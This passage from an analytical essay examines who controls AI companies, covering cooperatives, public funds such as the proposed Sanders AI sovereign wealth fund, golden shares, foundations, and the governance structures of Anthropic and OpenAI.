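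Other proposals would share inputs to AI, such as data, rather than ownership of a whole company. A data cooperative lets members decide together who may use their data and on what terms. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, examines such arrangements using the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation without selling them or handing them to the state. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules that members can change, monitoring, and penalties that start small.

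AI commons are weakest at penalizing free riders. Anyone can copy an open model, so the largest companies can profit from it without contributing to its upkeep, and the community can do little except complain or exclude them. A group that shares only one ingredient of AI also depends on whoever controls the others, so even a well-run data cooperative has to rent chips. Garrido-Merchán cites BLOOM, an openly available language model built in 2022, as a project that shared several ingredients at once. It is a good example of cooperation, but the international group of researchers who built it relied on a government for computing power, because they used a French public supercomputer.

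Raising capital is the biggest obstacle to a cooperative at the frontier of AI. Joining Mondragon costs about a year's pay at the lowest grade, which members can pay over five years. If an AI lab with 10,000 workers needed $100 billion, each would have to contribute $10 million. Even highly paid researchers couldn't do that, and putting all their savings into the firm that pays their wages would be reckless. The lab would have to borrow or take outside investment. Even without votes, lenders and investors may then insist on conditions that limit what members can decide.

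In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the main AI labs should become not-for-profit and collectively owned. They also see a strong case for national ownership or an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, because AI affects everyone and not just the people who work on it.

### Plural cooperativism

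The philosopher Hannes Kuch proposes to solve the capital problem by changing the whole economy. He thinks votes alone don't give workers control, because investors can punish a firm by selling its shares, which makes borrowing more expensive. Under his plan, plural cooperativism, nearly all businesses would become worker cooperatives. Every citizen would receive an inheritance from the state and use part of it to buy into the cooperative they joined. Public banks would lend the cooperatives additional money.

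Cooperatives could also sell shares to private investors, but a public shareholder would have to invest the same amount, and the private investors would get only a minority of the votes. If private investors supplied 40 percent of a firm's capital, for instance, the state would supply another 40 percent and the members 20. The private investors might get only a fifth of the board seats.

Claassen (2025), in *Varieties of Social Ownership*, accepts that workers need more than votes but asks why cooperatives should be the standard form. He cites the philosopher Alan Thomas, who compares a cooperative that runs oil refineries with one that grows fruit. The refinery workers would be far richer than the fruit growers for no good reason, if they could afford to buy in at all. AI labs would be an extreme case, with few workers and enormous capital. Claassen thinks state or trust ownership may suit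 such industries better. It may also give people outside the firm more say, since workers who have put their own savings into a cooperative can object that the money is theirs.

He also asks why a cooperative economy would need private shareholders. If everyone has an inheritance to invest and public banks lend freely, cooperatives might raise enough money without them. That may work for a furniture factory, but it is doubtful for a lab that needs $10 million per worker. If such a lab raised most of its money from investors, Kuch's matching rule would give the state as large a stake as theirs, and public banks might also be the lab's main lenders. The plan would disperse power within ordinary firms but give the government a great deal of power over the most capital-intensive ones.

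### When the workforce shrinks

Worker control disperses power only among the people who still work at the firm. Suppose an AI lab is a cooperative with 1,000 members, and its systems gradually take over most of their jobs. If the members who leave lose their votes and nobody replaces them, the last 20 will still have one vote each, but each vote will be 5 percent of the total in a company that may be far more powerful than it was with 1,000 members. Like the last members of Olympia Veneer, they would have good reason not to admit anyone else.

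Codetermination has a similar weakness because workers' board seats depend on the number of employees. If a German company shrank from 2,500 workers to 400 while its output grew, the workers' share of supervisory board seats could fall from half to zero. Lawmakers could base the threshold on revenue or computing power instead, but only 400 people would still be electing the worker representatives.

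Letting former workers keep their votes would slow the concentration, but it would give control to people who no longer know the firm. Customers would be a more lasting membership, because a lab can automate its staff and still have millions of users. A consumer cooperative would fit Hansmann's theory if a few labs gained monopoly power. But its members would be even more numerous and scattered than those of a rural electric cooperative, where managers already benefit from turnout below 10 percent.

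## Does public ownership spread power or hand it to the government?

Public ownership could give a say to people who neither work for an AI company nor buy anything from one. Even the largest consumer cooperative would leave these people out. But millions of citizens can't run a company themselves, so politicians or officials vote on their behalf, and may want different things than the citizens do.

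### Politicians as owners

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the main objection in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). Politicians who control a firm use it to win support, often by making it employ more people than it needs, while taxpayers and other shareholders bear the cost.

Suppose one of Larkfield's robot plants loses $4 million a year, and a minister thinks the votes of its workers are worth $3 million of public money. If Larkfield is private, keeping the plant open takes a $4 million subsidy, so the minister lets it close. If the state owns half of Larkfield and controls the board, the minister can order the plant to stay open, and the state loses only $2 million. In this simplified version of the argument, the minister keeps the plant open when

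*V* > *sC*

where *V* is the political value of the plant, *s* is the state's share of Larkfield's profits and *C* is the plant's annual loss. The temptation is greatest when politicians have control but the state has little money in the firm. The formula also implies that a minister would close the plant if the state owned all of Larkfield, but lost profits are easier to hide than a subsidy, so it might well stay open.

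Studies of state banks support the theory. Paola Sapienza (2004) found that Italian state-owned banks charged companies less than private banks did, and that the discount was larger where the party controlling the bank was stronger. Serdar Dinç (2005) found that state-owned banks in emerging markets increased their lending in election years relative to private banks.

The case for public ownership starts with the fact that each citizen has one vote in an election, whereas most shareholder votes would belong to the rich even if funds passed them all back to savers. Public ownership can also help when quality is hard to specify in a contract, as Vishny and Shleifer themselves argued with Oliver Hart in 1997. A company that runs a prison keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to hire cheaper, less experienced guards if its contract allows. A public manager gains little from doing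 so. The same could be true of safety work at an AI lab, although the argument weakens if the government comes to depend on the lab's profits.

### Norway, Brazil and Malaysia

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. Norway's, which invests the country's oil income, is worth more than $2 trillion. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on average and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company. It publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. In 2025 it voted against Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk, which was worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 percent of the votes supported the package.

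The fund also can't buy shares in Norwegian companies, so politicians can't use it to save a factory at home. But it is still open to political pressure. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because the government feared that the exclusions would force the fund to sell shares in America's largest technology companies.

Brazil's government has just over half the votes at the oil company Petrobras but less than half of the equity, a combination that is risky according to the formula. From 2011 to 2014, the government restrained inflation by making Petrobras sell fuel for less than it cost to import, which lost the company tens of billions of dollars. Over roughly the same period, building contractors overcharged Petrobras and passed part of the money to its executives and to political parties. Petrobras wrote off about $2 billion for this scheme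 in 2015.

Malaysia's 1MDB was nominally a state investment fund, but its constitution required the prime minister's written approval for major decisions. Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister and chair of the fund's advisory board at the same time. American prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015, and hundreds of millions reached Najib's bank accounts. The public held him to account only after the money was gone. Voters removed him in 2018, and he later went to prison.

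Small stakes and published votes explain only part of Norway's better record. The Norwegian state also owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, which has not had a scandal on the scale of Petrobras's. Norway had strong courts, a free press and a professional civil service before it found oil, and a country without them could copy the fund's rules and get a worse result.

### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, however little of the company they own. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to keep foreign buyers from taking over companies it had just privatised. The European Court of Justice later struck down many of them, including Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, for restricting the movement of capital.

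The Trump administration took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto closing certain plants, moving jobs abroad or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Three months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed its decision after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto.

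That is almost exactly the minister's decision about Larkfield's plant. A golden share entitles the state to no profits, so *s* is zero and keeping a plant open costs the government nothing. A golden share in an AI company might be narrower, covering only decisions such as selling the company abroad or releasing the weights of a dangerous model. The government could then block those decisions without choosing what the company builds, but an official could still threaten a veto to get something unrelated.

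### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed much more extensive public ownership in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, large enough to give a new federal fund half of each company. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. Existing investors would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

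In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies public ownership by arguing that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations without paying for them. That is a reasonable argument for a share of the profits, but a tax or royalty could collect that share without giving the government any votes. Sanders also wants votes, so that the public can block harmful decisions.

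The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, chips and computers for AI, large AI models or advanced robots. That threshold is low for a bill aimed at the largest companies, and even Larkfield might reach it. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those businesses from their AI operations within 90 days. By comparison, Electric Bond and Share took until 1961 to finish the breakup that Congress ordered in 1935.

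The separation rules would bar any entity with a non-AI business from holding an AI company, so Amazon and Google would presumably have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Read literally, the rules would also stop pension funds and asset managers from owning shares in AI companies, which Sanders probably did not intend.

The tax would also continue after the first payment, because a company that issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, with private investors and the fund each holding half, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. If it is then worth $110 billion, the fund has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion and the original investors have $45 billion, or $5 billion less than before. The original investors break even only if the $10 billion adds $20 billion to the company's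 value.

The tax could slow AI development more than any vote the fund cast, because leading labs have relied on selling huge amounts of stock. Labs would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and Chinese competitors would not pay the tax.

### Would everyone get $1,000?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payout of 5 percent would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The division is correct for a population of about 343 million:

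0.05 × $7 trillion / 343 million ≈ $1,020

A fund worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth far less than that, so the estimate must include chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology companies.

The source of the cash is much less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects to use the companies' dividends but admits that many of the companies are not profitable. Dividends go to all shareholders, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. American listed companies typically pay a little over 1 percent of their value in dividends. At 1 percent, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

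The bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment either. It authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and Congress could choose between cheques, health care, housing and other purposes.

In Alaska, the state government decides how much residents receive from a publicly owned fund. The Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income, held over $89 billion according to Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The state can draw about 5 percent a year, or roughly $5,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000 and most of the rest went to the state budget. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto.

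### Half the shares and half the votes

Owning half of a company could give the fund anything from complete control to no power, depending on the voting rules for its shares. In the earlier example of a dual-class company, the founder's 10 shares carry 100 votes and the public's 90 shares carry 90. The fund would receive 10 new founder shares and 90 new ordinary shares.

If the fund's founder shares keep their ten votes each, the fund has 190 of 380 votes. But many companies, including SpaceX, cut high-vote shares to one vote each when they change hands. Under that rule, the fund would have only 100 of 290 votes, or 34.5 percent, despite owning half the equity.

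| Votes on the fund's shares | Founder | Other investors | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest of each class | 26.3% | 23.7% | 50% |
| One vote each | 34.5% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| None | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% |

The bill supports the first row, though not conclusively. It requires new shares in exact proportion to every class, and overrides any company rule that limits issuing them or requires approval for it. The company would issue the shares directly to the Treasury, so founders would transfer nothing. But the Treasury would then transfer them to the fund, and the bill does not specify whether that transfer could trigger a clause that cuts votes. A founder would have good reason to argue in court that it did.

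Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board in his article, but the bill goes further. It requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and half the votes would usually be enough to elect the whole board because some of the other shareholders never vote. The fund would have all the power in the first row of the table, as measured by the power index for large blocks among many small holders.

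In the second row, if the founder and the fund voted independently, each would have 25 percent of the power and the small investors would have the other 50 percent. Neither could win without some of the small investors. The loophole in the bill would therefore spread power more widely than the rule its drafters apparently intended. A safer design would cap the fund's votes at about a third and cut the founder's extra votes too.

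Some AI companies have more complicated arrangements. For example, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If that right belongs to a class of stock, the fund would receive half of that class, but if it comes from a contract, the bill might not affect it.

### Who would choose the commissioners?

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own AI shares or work for an AI company in the five years after they left, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These are good protections against capture by the companies.

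The protections against capture by the government are weaker. The Senate majority leader would write the lists of candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House would write those for the other three. The minority party's leaders would write none, although Sanders's office calls the lists "bipartisan." If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it could choose all seven commissioners, filling three of the seats with independents or friendly members of the other party. The first commissioners would all get five-year terms, so their seats would open at about the same time.

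The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump remove members of commissions with similar protection while they challenged their dismissals in court.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Because the bill doesn't rank these goals, the commission could justify almost any decision by citing one of them. The fund's directors could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

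The fund would also be the industry's largest common owner, with half of every major competitor. The bill bans it from using its votes to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, or in any way that has that effect. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every director has the same goals. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the ban could prevent that if courts enforced it, because voting for a slowdown at both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably count as coordinating them.

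Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and it had not passed by early December 2026.

### Smaller stakes, with and without votes

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock and suggested that other American AI companies do the same, according to a Financial Times report summarised in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the government could use the shares to start an investment fund for the public. OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI and could pay its returns to households.

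If every company in Sanders's estimate gave the fund a 5 percent stake, the fund would be worth $700 billion, and a 5 percent payout would come to about $100 a person. A 5 percent stake would bring little voting power at a company with a controlling founder.

Trump supports the general idea. In June 2026 he told reporters that pieces of AI companies "could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner. The stakes under discussion were between 1 and 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and companies would give them voluntarily. By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal.

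In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned part of a struggling lab would find it harder to let the lab fail. In June, Fortune (2026) similarly criticized a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue AI companies, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

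The Intel deal is the administration's main precedent in the chip industry. In August 2025 the struggling chipmaker agreed to give the government about 10 percent of its stock, mostly in return for grants already promised under an earlier law (Fortune 2025). The commerce secretary said the stake carried no voting or governance rights, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*. According to Intel's more precise announcement, the government has no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

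The promise to vote with management gives power to Intel's managers. If 10 of every 100 votes always go to management, a challenger needs 50 of the other 90, or about 56 percent. If the promised shares had no votes, the balance among the other shareholders would not change.

The economist James Meade made the classic case for public ownership without control. Under his "topsy-turvy nationalisation", the state would own about half the country's shares and use the income to pay every citizen a dividend, while leaving management to the private sector. This would avoid the minister's temptation at Larkfield. But the scheme would make entrenchment worse if the existing owner is a founder with extra votes. In the last row of the table, the founder keeps a majority of the votes while their share of the equity falls from 10 to 5 percent, so they bear even less of the losses from their own bad decisions.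 A fund of this kind would not spread power, though it could share out the wealth from AI.

### Regulating a company you own

The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Nvidia could be next, although EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that Trump had not yet raised the idea with the company. The government already takes a share of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China in exchange for allowing some of those sales (CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*).

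Critics object that the government would be judging companies it profits from. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says of the government's current dealings with AI companies: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them" (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, which is not true of AI companies.

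Good evidence supports this worry. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to break environmental and drinking water laws, and less likely to face penalties when they did. The problem may be smaller if one public body owns a company and another regulates it, as in Norway's oil industry. Sanders would give the fund to a commission inside the Treasury, which also collects taxes from the same companies.

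Even a small stake gives the government a reason to favour growth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and points out that this would reinforce Trump's preference for light regulation. Payments to households could give voters the same reason to favour growth. Sanders wants to let the public slow AI down and to pay everyone out of its profits, so people who vote to slow it down could reduce their own payments.

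His supporters have a good reply to the suggestion that regulation is enough: voting shares would let the public influence decisions that no law covers. A public director could also learn about a dangerous project before any regulator did.

But the American government can already override AI companies without owning them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In November Trump said he had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Osmonbekov 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). The government owned no stake in Nvidia, although CBS News reported that Trump personally owned millions of dollars of its stock at the time.

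Half the votes would also give the government the power to remove directors who refuse its demands. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms earlier in 2026, the government could punish the company but not replace the people who had refused. Under the Sanders bill, a commission appointed by the president might have been able to replace them. It might instead have supported the refusal, if its members had been independent enough.

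Americans seem to want more control over AI but don't much trust the government to provide it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The survey asked about regulation, and people may feel differently about public ownership, especially if it paid them $1,000 a year.

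## Can a trust or foundation restrain an AI company?

A public fund would give a company's votes to political appointees. A founder who distrusts both politicians and investors can instead give the votes to a foundation or trust, whose trustees must pursue a stated purpose and can't keep any of the profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a version of this.

Suppose Larkfield's founder gives 600 of the company's 1,000 shares to a foundation that pays for medical research. The foundation can elect the whole board and gets $6 million of the $10 million annual profit, but its trustees receive only a fixed fee. If a dangerous robot would add $5 million a year to the profit, the trustees could reject it without losing any money themselves. They would also lose no money if they let the chief executive waste $5 million.

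A company's votes and profits can also go to different bodies. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the shares but has no votes, while a separate body with about 93 percent of the votes gets almost none of the profit. In 2022, the family of the clothing company Patagonia's founder made a similar split by putting all the voting stock into a purpose trust, which is run to achieve a stated aim and not for named beneficiaries.

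How well a trust or foundation can restrain a company depends partly on whether the company's managers can remove the trustees, whether the trustees have their own information and money, and who oversees the trustees. Oversight is a concern because trustees have no shareholders, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could complain.

### Denmark's industrial foundations

In East Asia, companies were worth less when the largest shareholder's votes far exceeded their investment. Foundation trustees have control without any personal investment, which suggests that companies under foundations should do badly. Denmark is the best place to test this, because industrial foundations, as economists call them, control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and many smaller firms there. Such foundations are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally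 stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's votes.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied the Danish foundations for three decades. He and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed companies under foundation control performed no worse than other listed companies. A 2018 study by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. One estimate from this group gives foundation-owned companies about a 60 percent chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10 percent for other Danish companies.

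The survival figures are weaker evidence for foundation ownership than they look, because a company whose owner refuses to sell can't disappear in a takeover, and founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already doing well. Foundation-owned companies also replace managers less often, which could mean patience or entrenchment. The results on returns are more useful, because they suggest that trustees with no money at stake don't usually ruin a company.

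Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation was more distant from the company, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. Trustees who help run a company have to judge their own work, as Mark Zuckerberg would at Meta.

### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares through a holding company, but has about 77 percent of the votes. By October 2025 the drug maker's share price had fallen by well over half from its 2024 peak, as the American company Eli Lilly took much of the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted to change most of the board at once. The directors proposed changing it more gradually, and the two sides could not agree.

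On October 21 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and the other six independent directors would leave. The next month shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He already chaired the foundation and was a former chief executive of the company. Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market.

The foundation therefore easily passes the first two tests. Novo Nordisk's directors can't dismiss the foundation's directors, and the foundation has its own investment company, staff and income. It is also an active owner. It removed seven of Novo Nordisk's directors on its own initiative, which State Street's funds would be very unlikely to do.

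It does much worse on the third. Investors with 72 percent of the shares could not have stopped the change, and the foundation's directors largely choose their own successors. The Danish Business Authority checks that such foundations obey the law and their charters, but it does not judge whether they have picked a good board. Sørensen's two posts also remove much of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable, because he chairs the body that should replace him if he turns out to be wrong about America.

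### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue directors who ignore this duty, so the legal form by itself moves little power away from investors. The share classes described in Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement move far more power away from them.

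| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
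| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with five seats for trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Zinner, it now has the right to elect four of seven, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Its trustees do not approve model releases and can influence them only through advice and their choice of directors.

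The founders' share elects the other three directors and decides nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the public's. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, so this rule will matter mainly after one leaves or abstains.

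Control of this kind requires very little stock. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together held about 9 percent of the company at its public offering price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but even after that, four founders with about 1 percent of the company between them could cast a majority of the general vote. Giving shares to charity also does not always mean giving up the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that chief executive Dario Amodei has permanent authority to vote the shares of two charities.

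The trust and the founders can check each other to some extent. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders would each have to agree. Four directors could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and the founders elect too few directors to reverse the decision. This is plural ownership, but control is shared between insiders and trustees whom the insiders once helped to appoint.

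Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report, adds that the company warned investors its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The company had already held back a model with strong hacking abilities and chosen not to build image and video generators. The founders' majority keeps out a bidder who would reverse such choices, but public shareholders can't stop the founders from reversing them. A trust already elected most of the board and would also have protected the company from investors, so the founders' share mainly protects the founders.

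### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that buyers paid $83 each for 1.127 billion Class A shares, or $93.5 billion in total, in the largest public offering ever. Existing shareholders sold about 2 percent of those shares and Anthropic issued the rest. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for individual investors. Seven companies, mostly suppliers, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

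Public buyers got roughly 6 percent of the company. They can vote, but Anthropic told them in its registration statement that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Few seem to have minded. The shares closed 17 percent above the IPO price on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but fell back to $88.91 the next day.

The buyers could at least read the rules before they paid. Earlier investors already owned part of Anthropic when it asked them in September to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors may also keep some influence apart from their votes, because Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than the sum it raised and it may well need their money again.

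### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

The existing trustees, not the founders or the public, choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit, so a majority of trustees could drop a dissenting colleague within a year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board. The exemption lets one of the founders learn about new trustees in advance.

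The trustees' jobs are fairly safe, but their powers are less secure. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the trust gained directors. Anthropic argued that an untested design might need correcting, which is a fair reason, because badly drafted rules that nobody can change would entrench the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic, which was keeping the trust's rules secret at the time, had not shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

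The terms of Anthropic's trust agreement stayed secret for three years. On October 7, 2026, the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, asked Anthropic to publish the agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, made the same complaint two weeks later. Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement on October 26, because of securities law rather than the years of criticism.

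The listing also changed who can use the override. The founders now cast 50.1 percent of the general vote, so investors can't assemble a majority without them, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Employees vote on such protections through their Class E stock, which Rijo reports they lose if they join a rival. Investors who want faster profits can no longer end the trust by themselves, which makes it more independent. But the managers it is supposed to restrain can now end it with the support of their staff, the same combination that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

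Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of their company for 90 days. Founders lose membership if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or give cause for removal, but successors may take their places, so the arrangement could outlast all seven. After founder control ends, the board will divide into three groups that stand for election in different years. The trust's right to elect most of the directors has no end date.

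The trust has not always used its power. According to the business ethicist Kingston, it gained a majority of the board in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned a month later, and the trust had still not replaced him by October 7, according to loops. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the company's chief executive could break most ties. The trustees had let their majority lapse for about five months, just as the company was preparing to give its founders a permanent say.

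Trustees are entitled to some information. Loops reports that Anthropic must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's lack of income is a bigger weakness. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. The trust's one share pays no dividends, so unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, it gets no income from the company's success. It would need money from elsewhere, most likely Anthropic, to hire engineers who could check the company's safety claims for the trustees.

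Trustees may also have their next job in mind. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he went easy on the company. But a trustee who can move straight to a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Commissioners of the proposed Sanders fund would have to wait five years before taking such a job.

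The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished people, and concern for their reputations may be the strongest check on them. Mowshowitz complains that they look like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The 2023 terms let the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but nobody represents the people it is meant to protect.

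### OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors and owed investors nothing. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a vote. This structure was formally stronger than Anthropic's, since no supermajority of investors or staff could overrule the board.

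The OpenAI nonprofit board's control over the company failed on its first serious use, in November 2023. The directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but the staff's threat to follow him to Microsoft forced them to take him back, even though nobody had removed the directors by any legal procedure.

The directors had also long lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. A board that depends on the chief executive for facts will struggle to prove a case against them. The directors explained so little that even Mira Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, sided with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the staff's letter three days later.

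A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but that the old board had acted within its discretion. However, the old board lacked a replacement the staff would work for and a source of money and computing power that did not depend on Microsoft. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had a former chief executive ready to take over and could pay its own bills without the company's cooperation.

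### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without caps, and a $40 billion funding round could have shrunk by half if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan for its nonprofit to give up control. Former employees, charities and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, were already investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

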